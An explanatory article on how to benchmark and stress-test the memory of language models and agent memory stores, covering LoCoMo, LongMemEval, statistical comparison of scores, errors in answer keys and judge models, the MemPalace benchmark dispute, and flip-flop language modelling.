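# Stress testing and benchmarking the memory of AI systems

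## Two questions to ask about an AI system's memory

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An agent is a language model with tools and instructions for carrying out a task over many steps. Both need to use facts they were given earlier. A model summarising a contract has to use a clause on page 40 when it describes page 90, and an assistant that someone has used for a year should be able to use the fact that they moved house in March. Memory here means holding such facts and retrieving them when a question requires them. It excludes what a model learned in training, which the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

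An evaluator may want to know how often a system's memory lets it answer correctly, or which inputs, if any, make it fail. The first question is usually answered with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare several systems by their average scores. The second calls for a stress test, a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. A system can do well on one type of test and badly on the other, so evaluators need to choose between them before choosing a dataset.

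### The context window and the memory store

The context window is the text that a language model can read at once when producing an answer. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window holds facts verbatim, but the model can still miss a fact or mistake a similar passage for it. Nothing in the window outlasts the session unless the system copies it elsewhere, so *AI Meets Brain* considers the window better suited to immediate instructions than to long-term knowledge.

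A memory store is an external record that an agent writes to and retrieves from across sessions. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) divide its operation into three steps. After a conversation $H$, the system condenses it into a summary $H'$. It then stores $H'$ by adding entries, merging them or overwriting old ones, which turns the existing record $M$ into $M'$. When a new query $Q$ arrives, the system retrieves a small set $R$ of entries and places them in the context window with the query. Suppose a user mentions that her sister will collect the children on Thursdays from May on. The summary may omit "from May on". The storage step may keep the old arrangement alongside the new one. Retrieval may return an entry about a Thursday yoga class. Any of these errors can lead to a wrong answer, and the answer alone does not show which one occurred.

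*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses the arrangement in one line:

$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's output at step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$. The term $\phi(o_t, s_t)$ covers what the agent currently observes and any other state it carries, and $\psi(M_t; q_t)$ is the material that the query $q_t$ retrieves from the store $M_t$. The operator $\oplus$ combines the two, most simply by putting them in one prompt. Because the parameters stay fixed, a fact that exists only in the store cannot influence the answer unless retrieval returns it, however capable the model is. Even if retrieval returns the fact, the model may overlook or misread it in the context window.

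A test meant for one kind of memory can easily end up testing the other. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that long-context benchmarks test a single pass over a given text and don't test a store's write-and-retrieve loop. Conversely, many papers on memory stores use LoCoMo, a set of multi-session dialogues whose conversations are 9,000 to 16,000 tokens long by the count in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Many current models can read one of these conversations whole, without a store.

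Some researchers now test both set-ups on the same questions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) compares models that read full conversation histories with six memory agents. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on LongMemEval, a benchmark whose histories run to about 115,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% when it read the full history, 65.6% with StateMem, the store that the paper introduces, and 59.4% with Mem0, the next best store. At that length, then, a store did not improve this model's accuracy. The case for a store must rest on cost, or on histories too long for the model's context window, such as those in BEAM, a benchmark that goes up to 10 million tokens according to *When Does Memory Help?*.

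### Average case and worst case

Let $x$ be one test input, for instance a conversation history with a question about it, and let $f$ be the system under test. A checker, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, returns $v(x,f)=1$ for a right answer and $0$ for a wrong one. The inputs come from a test distribution $D$, the rule or process that determines which inputs appear and how often. A benchmark score is average correctness over $D$:

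$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,v(x,f)\,]$$

The evaluator estimates it as the share of right answers on a finite set of questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *New Report* of February 2026 on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes two readings of that share. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy, but even that is an aggregate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a test on held-out data (examples kept back from training) as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Such a test guarantees nothing about any particular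 input, or about any group of inputs that is rare in $D$.

In a stress test, the evaluator can search the set $V$ of valid inputs for some $x$ with $v(x,f)=0$, or measure accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_Q(f)$, under a different distribution $Q$ that makes rare, hard inputs common. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, testing the memory of a single bit with distributions that "amplify the probabilities of the rare sequences".

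The word "valid" matters in both forms. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, require that a human would still judge the stated answer correct after the tester alters the input. If a user gives two phone numbers for a woman and never says which is current, the question "What is her number?" has no right answer, and we learn nothing about a system's memory from an answer marked wrong.

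An invented example shows how far average and worst case can diverge. A benchmark has 1,000 questions about facts in long conversations. Fifty of them concern facts that the user updated twice, say an address that changed in spring and again in autumn. Two systems give these numbers of correct answers:

| System | Facts updated twice (50 questions) | All other questions (950) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
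| A | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| B | 46 | 874 | 920 |

A ranks first, with 95% to B's 92%. B is right 92% of the time in both columns, so this division reveals no pattern in its 80 errors. A answers 950 questions correctly but gets all 50 questions about facts that changed twice wrong. Each question a system gets wrong is a failure case, meaning one valid input on which the system errs. If A's 50 failure cases share a cause, as their uniformity suggests, they make up a failure mode, which is a describable group of inputs on which the system fails repeatedly for a shared reason. Anyone who knows the description can trigger A's failure at will by changing a fact twice and then asking about it. Someone trying to make B fail would need 12 or 13 new questions on average.

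How much the failure lowers A's score depends on the share $q$ of users' questions that concern twice-updated facts. A scores $1-q$ and B stays at 92%, so A leads as long as $q$ is under 8%. In the benchmark, $q = 5\%$, and A would have scored 100% if the fifty questions about such facts had been left out. Under a stress distribution in which half the questions concern such facts, A drops to 50%.

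The strict worst case, the minimum of $v(x,f)$ over all valid inputs, is zero for both systems because B also fails on some inputs. A search that stops at the first wrong answer therefore cannot distinguish them. The more useful result of a stress test is a description of the failing group, which shows how the two systems differ. For applications in which facts seldom change, however, A is the better system.

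The existing questions are enough to reveal A's weakness if they are labelled by number of updates. D'Amour and colleagues call breaking down results this way a stratified evaluation and count it as a kind of stress test. They also list shifted evaluations, which draw inputs from a changed distribution, as $Q$ does, and contrastive evaluations, which alter a single input and check whether the output changes as it should. For memory, a contrastive evaluation could use the same conversation with and without the second change of address. Stratifying takes the least work of the three, but it can only expose weaknesses related to the properties that someone thought to group the questions by.

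### What separates the two activities in practice

People who build a benchmark choose inputs to represent a range of uses, without regard to which systems will later run, while people who run a stress test choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, sometimes after watching the system under test. Official guidance makes a similar distinction. A NIST glossary defines "model testing" by its pre-defined set of prompts and classes adversarial prompting and stress testing by humans as red teaming. NAAIMES (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, excludes adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents draft guidance from January 2026, states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

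Benchmarks and stress tests also produce different results. A benchmark gives one or a few scores per system and a ranking. A stress test gives the inputs that caused failures, so that others can replay them, and at best a failure mode with its failure rate, such as "wrong on facts updated twice, 50 out of 50". That rate applies only to the inputs the tester chose and does not estimate how often users will encounter the failure.

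Benchmarks and stress tests also differ in when they stop. A benchmark run is complete once every system has answered every question, and more questions would only make the averages more precise. A stress test has no fixed endpoint. It may stop when it finds a failure or when the budget runs out, and if it finds no failure, the search may have been too short. Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% on their one-bit task as a reasoning error.

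A published test's label does not show whether the test is used for stress testing or benchmarking. D'Amour and colleagues call StereoSet, a fixed dataset that measures whether language models favour social stereotypes, "a set of stress tests", but it also has a public leaderboard. Garg and colleagues put "stress-testing" in their subtitle and call the work a diagnostic benchmark, with five fixed datasets aimed at particular operations of a store. Liu and colleagues use both terms for their task. A tester who deliberately picks hard inputs and then freezes them has a sample from some $Q$, and can rank systems on it as on any other dataset. The ranking then holds for $Q$, and the test can miss failure modes that the tester did not anticipate, just as an ordinary benchmark can.

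### Stress testing in language processing before 2023

Most of these ideas are older than memory stores. Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Such a sentence is called a decoy in tests of memory. For the question of which city Tesla moved to in 1880 (Prague), they added a sentence about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer. The average F1 score, which gives credit for words shared with the true answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4% across sixteen published models.

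That figure comes from a search that tried every approved sentence, up to five per question, on each model and kept the most damaging one. The model that scored highest on the original questions fell from 81.1% to 39.4% with the worst sentence and to 49.8% with a random one. Human readers, the control group, fell from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst sentence but only to 89.2% with a random one. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger human drop to ordinary slips, because a worst-of-five rule gives readers five chances to make one. System B above, with an independent 8% chance of error on each of five variants, would fail 34% of the time under such a rule without any special weakness. The models' losses are far too large to explain this way, even with a random sentence.

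The term "stress test" seems to have entered this literature a year later, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits the term to that paper, by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues. They borrowed it from engineering, where testers push a system past its normal operating load to find weaknesses and to confirm that it meets its specification. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Naik and colleagues took a sample of the mistakes that the best model of its type made on MultiNLI, the standard dataset, and sorted them by causes such as negation and word overlap. They then generated large test sets for the common causes. Some of the alterations were very mild. One set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves the right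 answer unchanged.

Of the six models they tested, the one with the highest ordinary score, 74.2%, came last on that set with 39.5%, where guessing gives 33%. It also came last on word overlap, numbers and spelling errors. A crude baseline that ignores word order, with an ordinary score of 63.5%, beat it on all four. The tests targeted causes of error found in the leading model's own mistakes, so its last place is weaker evidence about ordinary scores in general than it seems, though its accuracy did fall. Naik and colleagues meant their tests to supplement the existing evaluation, not replace it.

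*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the practice into a routine called CheckList. The tester draws up a grid of capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, against types of test, then fills the cells with examples from templates. One cell is close to a memory problem. Two models that decide whether a pair of questions means the same thing had about 91% accuracy on the usual dataset. Given pairs like "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?", one model wrongly labeled them duplicates 61.8% of the time and the other 96.8%. An assistant that made this error would have trouble with stale facts, which are facts that a later statement has replaced. The test uses short sentences with no history to search, so the error comes from how the model reads, and a perfect memory store would not fix it.

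D'Amour and colleagues moved the argument from single weaknesses to how much models with similar ordinary test scores can still differ. They trained BERT, a language model, five times from different random starting points, and fine-tuned each copy twenty times on MultiNLI. The 100 resulting models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test set. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, and the ordinary score gave little indication of which models would do well. Rank correlations between ordinary and stress-test accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, and most were close to zero.

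The 100 models' ordinary scores lie within one percentage point of each other, so they could predict little, and the result does not extend to models that differ widely. For image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that larger models with more training data improve on both ordinary and stress tests. The finding matters when an evaluator must choose between models with nearly equal scores, or replaces a system with a retrained version that has the same score. The retrained version needs its own stress test because, as D'Amour and colleagues conclude, a stress-test result describes one trained model and cannot stand for its architecture or training method.

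## Ranking memory systems and checking the ranking

Ranking memory systems by average score requires histories, questions, an answer key and a marking method. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) counts among the field's standard benchmarks, differ in most of these, and the differences affect how systems rank.

### How a memory benchmark is made

LoCoMo has ten generated dialogues. LongMemEval sets its questions in chat histories between a user and an assistant, whose length testers can scale. *EvalMem* (2026) counts about 50 sessions per history in LongMemEval-S, the commonly used version.

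LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, or nearly 200 per dialogue. Of these, 1,540 have an answer in the dialogue. The other 446 do not, so the system should decline to answer them. The answerable questions are single-hop (needing one fact), multi-hop (combining several facts), temporal or open-domain. Papers use different subsets of the questions, so two LoCoMo scores may come from different tests. *EvalMem* scores all 1,986, while *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 314 answerable questions about the last two dialogues.

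LongMemEval has 500 questions of six types, which Yu and colleagues count as follows:

| Question type | What the question needs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session user | something the user said in one session | 70 |
| Single-session assistant | something the assistant said in one session | 56 |
| Single-session preference | a recommendation that fits the user's tastes | 30 |
| Multi-session | facts from several sessions, combined | 133 |
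| Temporal reasoning | dates, order or elapsed time | 133 |
| Knowledge update | the current value of a fact that changed | 78 |

Thirty of the 500, scattered across these types, have no answer in the history.

Benchmark makers usually extract the answer key from finished conversations, but Spencer starts with a program that scripts a fictional user's life as a list of facts, each with the dates between which it is true. A language model then writes chats and emails containing those facts, and a check confirms that each fact appears in the text. The answer key comes from the list, so misreading a conversation cannot introduce errors into it. The text can still fail to support an answer, so Spencer gave a model the complete text and asked it 220 generated questions. It answered 215 correctly, and Spencer dropped the other five.

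Exact-match grading would reject "45 minutes" when the reference answer is "45 minutes each way". Most memory benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, then marks the system's answer right or wrong.

The last step is to average the scores, which weights each question type by how many questions of that type the benchmark's makers happened to write. Multi-session and temporal questions make up 53% of LongMemEval, and preference questions make up 6%. Yu and colleagues tested several stores on a sample of 100 questions. StructMem, the best existing store, got 82%, while retrieving the 50 most relevant messages got 75%. But on the 11 questions about something the assistant had said, StructMem got 4 right and plain retrieval got all 11. Someone whose users often ask about earlier answers, such as a recipe the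 assistant gave them, would therefore want plain retrieval despite its lower average.

A benchmark's headroom also matters. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) lists Mem0's scores with an algorithm that Mem0's makers released in April 2026: 93.4% on LongMemEval, 85.0% on LoCoMo and 62% on BEAM-1M, the version of BEAM with million-token histories. When scores are near 93%, a few dozen questions determine the differences between strong systems.

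### Error bars on a score and on a difference

Suppose a vendor advertises 96.4% on LongMemEval and cites 94.8% for a rival. With 500 questions, the vendor's system answered 482 correctly and the rival's answered 474. Would the order hold on 500 new questions of the same kind?

The standard error gives the typical distance between a measured score and the average the system would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ questions it is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which comes to 0.83 percentage points for the vendor and 0.99 for the rival. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

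$$\sqrt{\frac{0.964\times 0.036}{500}+\frac{0.948\times 0.052}{500}}\approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. The gap of 1.6 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much, in one direction or the other, about 22% of the time.

The runs are not independent, though, because both systems answered the same questions. Only questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the vendor's system answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the rival answers correctly. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and McNemar's test gives the probability $p$ of a split between $b$ and $c$ at least as uneven as the one observed.

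The totals fix $b-c$ at 8 but leave $b+c$ open. The vendor's system made 18 errors and the rival 26, and everything depends on how many of these errors fall on the same questions:

| Errors in common | Only the vendor right ($b$) | Only the rival right ($c$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 18 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 17 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |

Every row has the same two percentages. In the top row, the advertised lead could easily be luck, while in the bottom row, the rival fails every question that the vendor's system fails and eight more. A reader with only the totals cannot tell which row applies. Per-question results for both systems would show which one does, and the vendor already has the results for its own system from the run that produced the score.

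Comparing two systems question by question can make a large difference in practice. *EvalMem* added a search index to a store called EverMemOS and reran the 1,986 LoCoMo questions. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.4%. If the two runs are treated as independent, the difference is 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to be evidence of an improvement. But the index corrected 40 wrong answers and made 20 right answers wrong. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.01 if the index made no difference. Pairing helps this much because the two versions were both right or both wrong on 97% of the questions. Two stores with unrelated designs would disagree more often, so pairing would help less.

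Both calculations assume that each question is an independent draw, which is doubtful for LoCoMo. If a store garbles one of the ten dialogues, it may lose many of the 200 or so questions about it. With $m$ questions per dialogue and an average correlation $\rho$ between answers about the same dialogue, the standard error of a score grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. A correlation of only 0.02 would more than double it. Adding questions about the same ten dialogues does little to reduce this error, so the test needs more dialogues.

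Spencer deals with this by resampling whole users instead of single questions when estimating uncertainty. In one comparison on 14 users, a layered store beat the next-best store by 2.7 points. McNemar's test on single answers gave $p = 0.01$, but the interval from resampling users ran from 0.2 to 5.5 points, barely excluding zero. Spencer also ran every system three times, since language models can give different answers to the same input. Repetition averages out that variation but doesn't add new questions to the original 275.

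### Errors in the answer key and the judge

A standard error accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for marking mistakes, whose effect on the score stays the same however many questions there are.

Spencer reports that Penfield Labs audited LoCoMo's answer key and found errors that affect the score in 99 of the 1,540 answerable questions (6.4%). The audit has not been peer reviewed, but Penfield Labs published the material needed to repeat it, and Spencer says an open issue on the benchmark's own code repository supports the finding. Yu and colleagues found nearly the same rate in their own part of the data, where their annotators identified wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 questions (6.1%), with faults such as the wrong person or an incorrect date.

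A system that answered all 1,540 questions correctly would score about 93.6% if a strict judge marked it against this key. Marks above that come from repeating the key's mistakes or from a lenient judge. But every system is marked against the same wrong entries, so the errors affect absolute scores more than rankings.

Penfield Labs also tested a judge model by giving it deliberately wrong answers, of which it accepted 62.81%. The consequences for a ranking follow from a line of algebra. Let $a$ be a system's true accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

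$$\hat a = s\,a + f\,(1-a) = f + (s-f)\,a.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every system, and $s$ is larger than $f$, a more accurate system scores higher on average, so the expected ranking is correct. But the gaps between systems shrink by the factor $s-f$. With $f = 0.6281$ and $s = 1$, true accuracies of 60% and 80% would appear as about 85% and 93%. The 20-point lead shrinks to about 7.4 points, which chance variation in the choice of questions can more easily hide.

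Yu and colleagues measured how often a judge makes such errors in an ordinary run. They had three annotators check all 5,068 labels that their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave to 13 methods on LongMemEval and 12 on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval, the judge was wrong on 2.6% of labels, rejecting 18 correct answers and accepting 16 wrong ones. On LoCoMo, it was wrong on 7.8%, and 293 of the 294 errors were correct answers that it rejected. For example, it rejected "3" where the key had "3 weddings", and it failed to work out that "last week" meant the date in the key.

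This seems to contradict what Penfield Labs found. By the corrected scores, the judge accepted only one of the roughly 1,300 wrong answers that the methods gave in the LoCoMo run. But deliberately written wrong answers can be harder to spot than systems' own mistakes, and the two tests may have used different judge models. The 62.81% figure is best read as a stress-test result, not as the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers in a normal evaluation.

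In the audit by Yu and colleagues, $s$ also differed between systems. The judge rejected about 6% of the correct LoCoMo answers from a method called NanoMemory, but about 20% of those from LightMem and Mem0. Errors that depend on how a system phrases its answers can change the ranking. On the judge's labels, NanoMemory scored 68% on LoCoMo and plain retrieval scored 67%, but on the corrected labels plain retrieval led 74% to 72%.

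### The MemPalace dispute

Besides accidental marking errors, a published score can mislead because of what its owner chose to measure. The claims made for MemPalace contain several examples. MemPalace is an open-source memory store released in April 2026 that collected more than 47,000 GitHub stars within two weeks. It keeps conversations word for word and files them under "wings" and "rooms", after the ancient technique of remembering things by placing them in an imagined building. Dey and Viradecha analysed its code and benchmark results, drawing in part on an audit that an independent researcher had posted on the project's GitHub page.

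The most widely quoted figure for MemPalace was 96.6% on LongMemEval. This is a retrieval score, Recall@5, which counts a question as a success if at least one of the five results returned comes from a session containing the answer, even if the question requires several sessions. It does not test whether a model can answer the question. When a language model answered the questions from what MemPalace retrieved, accuracy was about 67%.

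Dey and Viradecha report that a bare installation of ChromaDB, the general-purpose database the palace is built on, also scores 96.6% on unedited text with its default settings. Using the room labels in the search lowered the score to 89.4%, so the 96.6% is not evidence that the filing scheme helps.

MemPalace's makers also claimed a score of 500 out of 500 on LongMemEval. They reached it over several rounds of changes, using a language model to reorder the search results, and gained the last 0.6 percentage points by fixing particular wrong answers. Tuning a system on the test questions makes its score a less reliable guide to how it would do on new ones. The makers later replaced the figure with 98.4% on 450 questions that they had not used for tuning.

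MemPalace got its perfect score on LoCoMo because its makers had set the store to return 50 results per question, which for LoCoMo's short dialogues means nearly the whole conversation. If a conversation consists of $N$ pieces and a store returns $k$ of them at random, it includes any given piece with probability $k/N$. Once $k$ reaches $N$, every store has 100% recall. With ten results, MemPalace's recall was 60.3%, or 88.9% when a language model reordered the candidates. Returning the whole dialogue is a good way to answer LoCoMo questions, but it doesn't test retrieval.

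The maintainers accepted the criticisms and withdrew the disputed numbers. They also took down their tables comparing MemPalace with other products, because the tables listed its retrieval recall in the same column as other systems' answer accuracy. The two measures differ by almost 30 points for MemPalace, which is more than enough to move it from a low rank to first.

Dey and Viradecha offer a replacement table, which they say compares Recall@5 throughout, but it also needs some caution. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the figure for one system, Zep, as its approximate result on "LongMemEval-like tasks", and they describe Mem0's 93.4% only as a "LongMemEval score". They call the gap between Mem0 and MemPalace's 96.6% "within statistical noise" for many practical purposes. If both were scored on 500 questions, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors, which is more than noise usually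 produces. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

Even answer accuracy is hard to compare across publications. Dey and Viradecha's table lists the older version of Mem0 at about 49%. Yu and colleagues measured 64% for Mem0 on their 100 questions, and the comparison with StateMem described earlier gave it 59.4%. The software versions, answering models and question samples differ, and any of these could account for much of the spread. A ranking built from these figures would depend heavily on which paper each one came from.

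### Rankings that cross as histories grow

Even if the metric is right, the answer key has no errors and every system ran under the same conditions, the ranking may still not hold in actual use if the test histories are much shorter than the ones the system will face. Spencer tested this by following six scripted users for nine weeks. Every memory store answered the same 108 questions as of weeks 3, 6 and 9, with the correct answers updated to each date. Each store answered every question three times, giving 324 answers per store at each date, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all of them.

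The ranking compares four memory designs. The curated map is a document of limited size that a language model keeps up to date, deleting entries when space runs short. The vector store keeps every record and retrieves those most similar to the question. The graph stores facts as links between people and things, and records who stated each one. The layered store keeps the graph's links and a log of events, with a short summary written by a language model on top.

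| Accuracy | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Vector store | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered store | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |

After three weeks, the map has 17 more correct answers than the graph. That lead is only 1.6 standard errors when calculated from the totals alone, but where the two stores differed, the map was right 32 times and the graph 15, which gives $p = 0.019$. After nine weeks, the graph leads by 39 answers, having been right in 57 disagreements and wrong in 18. An evaluator who deployed the map because it led at week three would have had the worse store by week nine.

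A reliable lead at each end does not show that the lead changed, so Spencer calculated how far the gap between graph and map moved for each user. The gap moved toward the graph by 17.3 points on average. It moved that way for five of the six users and did not change for the sixth. If the length of the history made no difference, each user's change would be equally likely to go either way. Six users allow 64 combinations of directions, so even a unanimous result has a two-sided probability of 2/64, or 0.031. The user with no change raises it to 4/64, or 0.063. When Spencer had a judge model from a different developer mark all the answers again, the gap moved toward the graph for all six users, by 24.1 points on average. This gives a probability of 0.031, the lowest possible on this test with six users.

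Spencer attributes the crossing to the map discarding old material. On questions about the earliest part of the history, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose to 100%. A control that read the full history answered 160 of 162 of these questions correctly across the three dates, so the age of the material did not itself make the questions hard.

The published counts show that discarding old entries can explain only part of the change. Between week 3 and week 9, the gap moved by 56 answers in the graph's favor. Questions on early material account for 16 of these, since the map lost 13 answers and the graph gained 3. The other 40 come from the remaining questions, on which the graph gained 44 answers and the map gained 4. The loss of old entries doesn't explain why the graph improved so much on these questions as the history grew. Keeping everything isn't enough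 either. The vector store discarded nothing, yet its accuracy on the earliest material fell from 88.9% to 70.4% because its searches returned newer records that resembled the old ones.

The results also call for caution because the users are synthetic, one model wrote every answer, and Spencer, the sole author, distributes the layered store as a software library. The layered store was also designed partly in response to an earlier version's failure on Spencer's 14-user test. Spencer's connection to the layered store casts less doubt on the crossing between map and graph, since neither is the product being distributed. At week nine, the layered store had no accuracy advantage over reading the entire transcript that held up under both judges, though it read only about half as much text.

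### Which changes leave a ranking standing

A memory ranking can be correct even when keys are faulty, judges are fallible and results depend on length. A score of 75% is right only if the key and the judge are right, but system A can still correctly rank above system B if the errors affect both about equally, or if A's lead is larger than the difference in how they are affected. Spencer relies on this argument to justify using one judge for all systems, so that shared errors cancel out, but concedes that errors tied to a system's style of answering do not.

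*EvalMem* provides some support. It scored seven stores on LoCoMo with GPT-5-mini as the judge, then rescored the same answers with GPT-4o. No score changed by more than 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same, even though two neighbouring pairs were only 0.4 and 0.6 points apart. However, both judges come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini also agreed with human annotators on 96.7% of a sample of 120 answers, so there were few errors for a second judge to reveal.

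The human audit by Yu and colleagues is a harder test, since it replaced the judge's labels with people's. Excluding control runs that received the relevant evidence directly, the two versions of their own system, LazyMem, stayed at the top on both benchmarks. Lower in the LongMemEval ranking, LightMem overtook NanoMemory and a method called MemT overtook Mem0. Some of LazyMem's leads are still not secure. On LoCoMo, the corrected scores are 75% for both versions of LazyMem and 74% for plain retrieval, a difference of a few questions out of 314. On the 100 LongMemEval questions, the larger version's lead over StructMem, 93% to 83%, is substantial, but the smaller version's lead, 85% to 83%, is well within chance.

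Changing the judge can also affect whether a close result is statistically significant. When Spencer had the judge from another developer mark the 14-user test again, the layered store still ranked above the curated map, but its lead was no longer significant ($p$ rose from 0.01 to 0.15).

The same seven stores in *EvalMem* make it possible to compare a change of judge with other changes. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Measured against the default order on LoCoMo, the published scores give these values:

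| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge model, from GPT-5-mini to GPT-4o | 1.00 |
| Language model in the stores, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 | 0.96 |
| Dataset, from LoCoMo to DynaMem-Bench | 0.93 |
| Embedding model, from a common one to each store's own | 0.71 |
| Dataset, from LoCoMo to LongMemEval-S | 0.32 |

The same team built DynaMem-Bench, a set of conversations in which users' circumstances keep changing. To make the comparison fair, the team had given all seven stores the same embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a store can search for texts with similar meanings. When the stores used their own embedding models, EverMemOS rose from third place to first and O-Mem fell from second to fourth. MemBox dropped from 63.2% to 56.4% and from fifth place to last. The ranking with the common model shows which design is better when the search component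 is equal, but the ranking with the stores' own models applies to someone who installs a store with its default settings.

Switching between the field's two standard benchmarks gives the lowest correlation between rankings. TiMem is first on LoCoMo and fifth on LongMemEval-S, while GAM goes from last to fourth. Some of this reshuffling is noise, since third, fourth and fifth place on LongMemEval-S are within one point of each other. The reversal between TiMem and EverMemOS is less likely to be noise. TiMem leads EverMemOS by 2.9 points on LoCoMo and trails it by 6.6 on LongMemEval-S, and each gap is more than two standard errors if the questions are treated as independent. LoCoMo's questions are probably not independent, because they come from only ten dialogues, so the evidence for TiMem's lead there is weaker than the evidence for EverMemOS's lead on LongMemEval-S.

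The high correlation for the language model may not hold generally either. Spencer cites another 2026 study, MemDelta, in which the order of memory methods flipped when the answering model came from a different family. The stores in *EvalMem* kept nearly the same order with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, though a few with almost equal scores changed places.

A published ranking is therefore most useful for ruling out stores that are far behind on a benchmark resembling the intended use. For choosing among the rest, a small trial is more useful than another leaderboard, provided it uses the embedding and language models that will run in practice and histories as long as the ones the store will eventually hold. If the full history fits in the context window, a run that reads all of it shows whether a store is needed. If the evaluator keeps the answers to each question, even a gap of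 one or two points may be enough to decide.

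## A complete stress test of one bit of memory

The answer keys and judges of memory benchmarks are sometimes wrong, so a correct answer may be marked as an error. Liu and colleagues introduced flip-flop language modelling in 2023 to test the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The test avoids marking mistakes by reducing memory to a single bit, a value that is either 0 or 1, so that a short program can generate every question with its correct answer. It is also simple enough to follow from the rules of the task to the likely causes of the errors.

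### The write, read and ignore instructions

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. A flip-flop string imitates it with three instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction `w` (write) stores the value after it. The value after `r` (read) must match the most recently written value, and the value after `i` (ignore) has no effect. The first instruction in every string is a write, and the last is a read.

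In the string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the write stores 0, the two ignores change nothing, and the read returns 0, so the string is valid. The values after the ignores are decoys. The string `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is invalid because the second write replaces the 0 with a 1, so the read should return 1. A model that answered 0 would be returning a stale value.

During a test, the model receives the string up to an `r` and predicts the next symbol. Liu and colleagues score only these predictions, because the values after writes and ignores are random. Every read has one correct answer, the most recently written value, because at least one write comes before it. The checker compares the model's prediction with that value.

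Liu and colleagues count anything below 100% as failure partly because they prove that a Transformer can do the task with just two layers, each with one attention head (the component that looks up earlier symbols). They also worry that errors will add up when a larger computation relies on many such lookups. A model that gets 99.9% of reads right would complete a chain of 100 reads without error only about 90% of the time. Such chains are common in principle. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes implies that layers of flip-flops can simulate a large class of machines with finitely many states, and even adding two long numbers requires carrying a digit from one column to the next.

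### Making rare strings common

A program generates the strings by choosing each instruction at random, apart from the first and the last. All strings have 512 symbols, or 256 instructions with their values. Liu and colleagues trained their models on one mix of instructions and tested them on two others as well:

| Strings | Ignore | Write | Read | Average writes per string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
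| Training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26 |
| Sparse test | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.5 |
| Dense test | 10% | 45% | 45% | 115 |

The two stress tests use the same rules and string length as training and differ only in their probabilities. Any string in them could in theory turn up in training.

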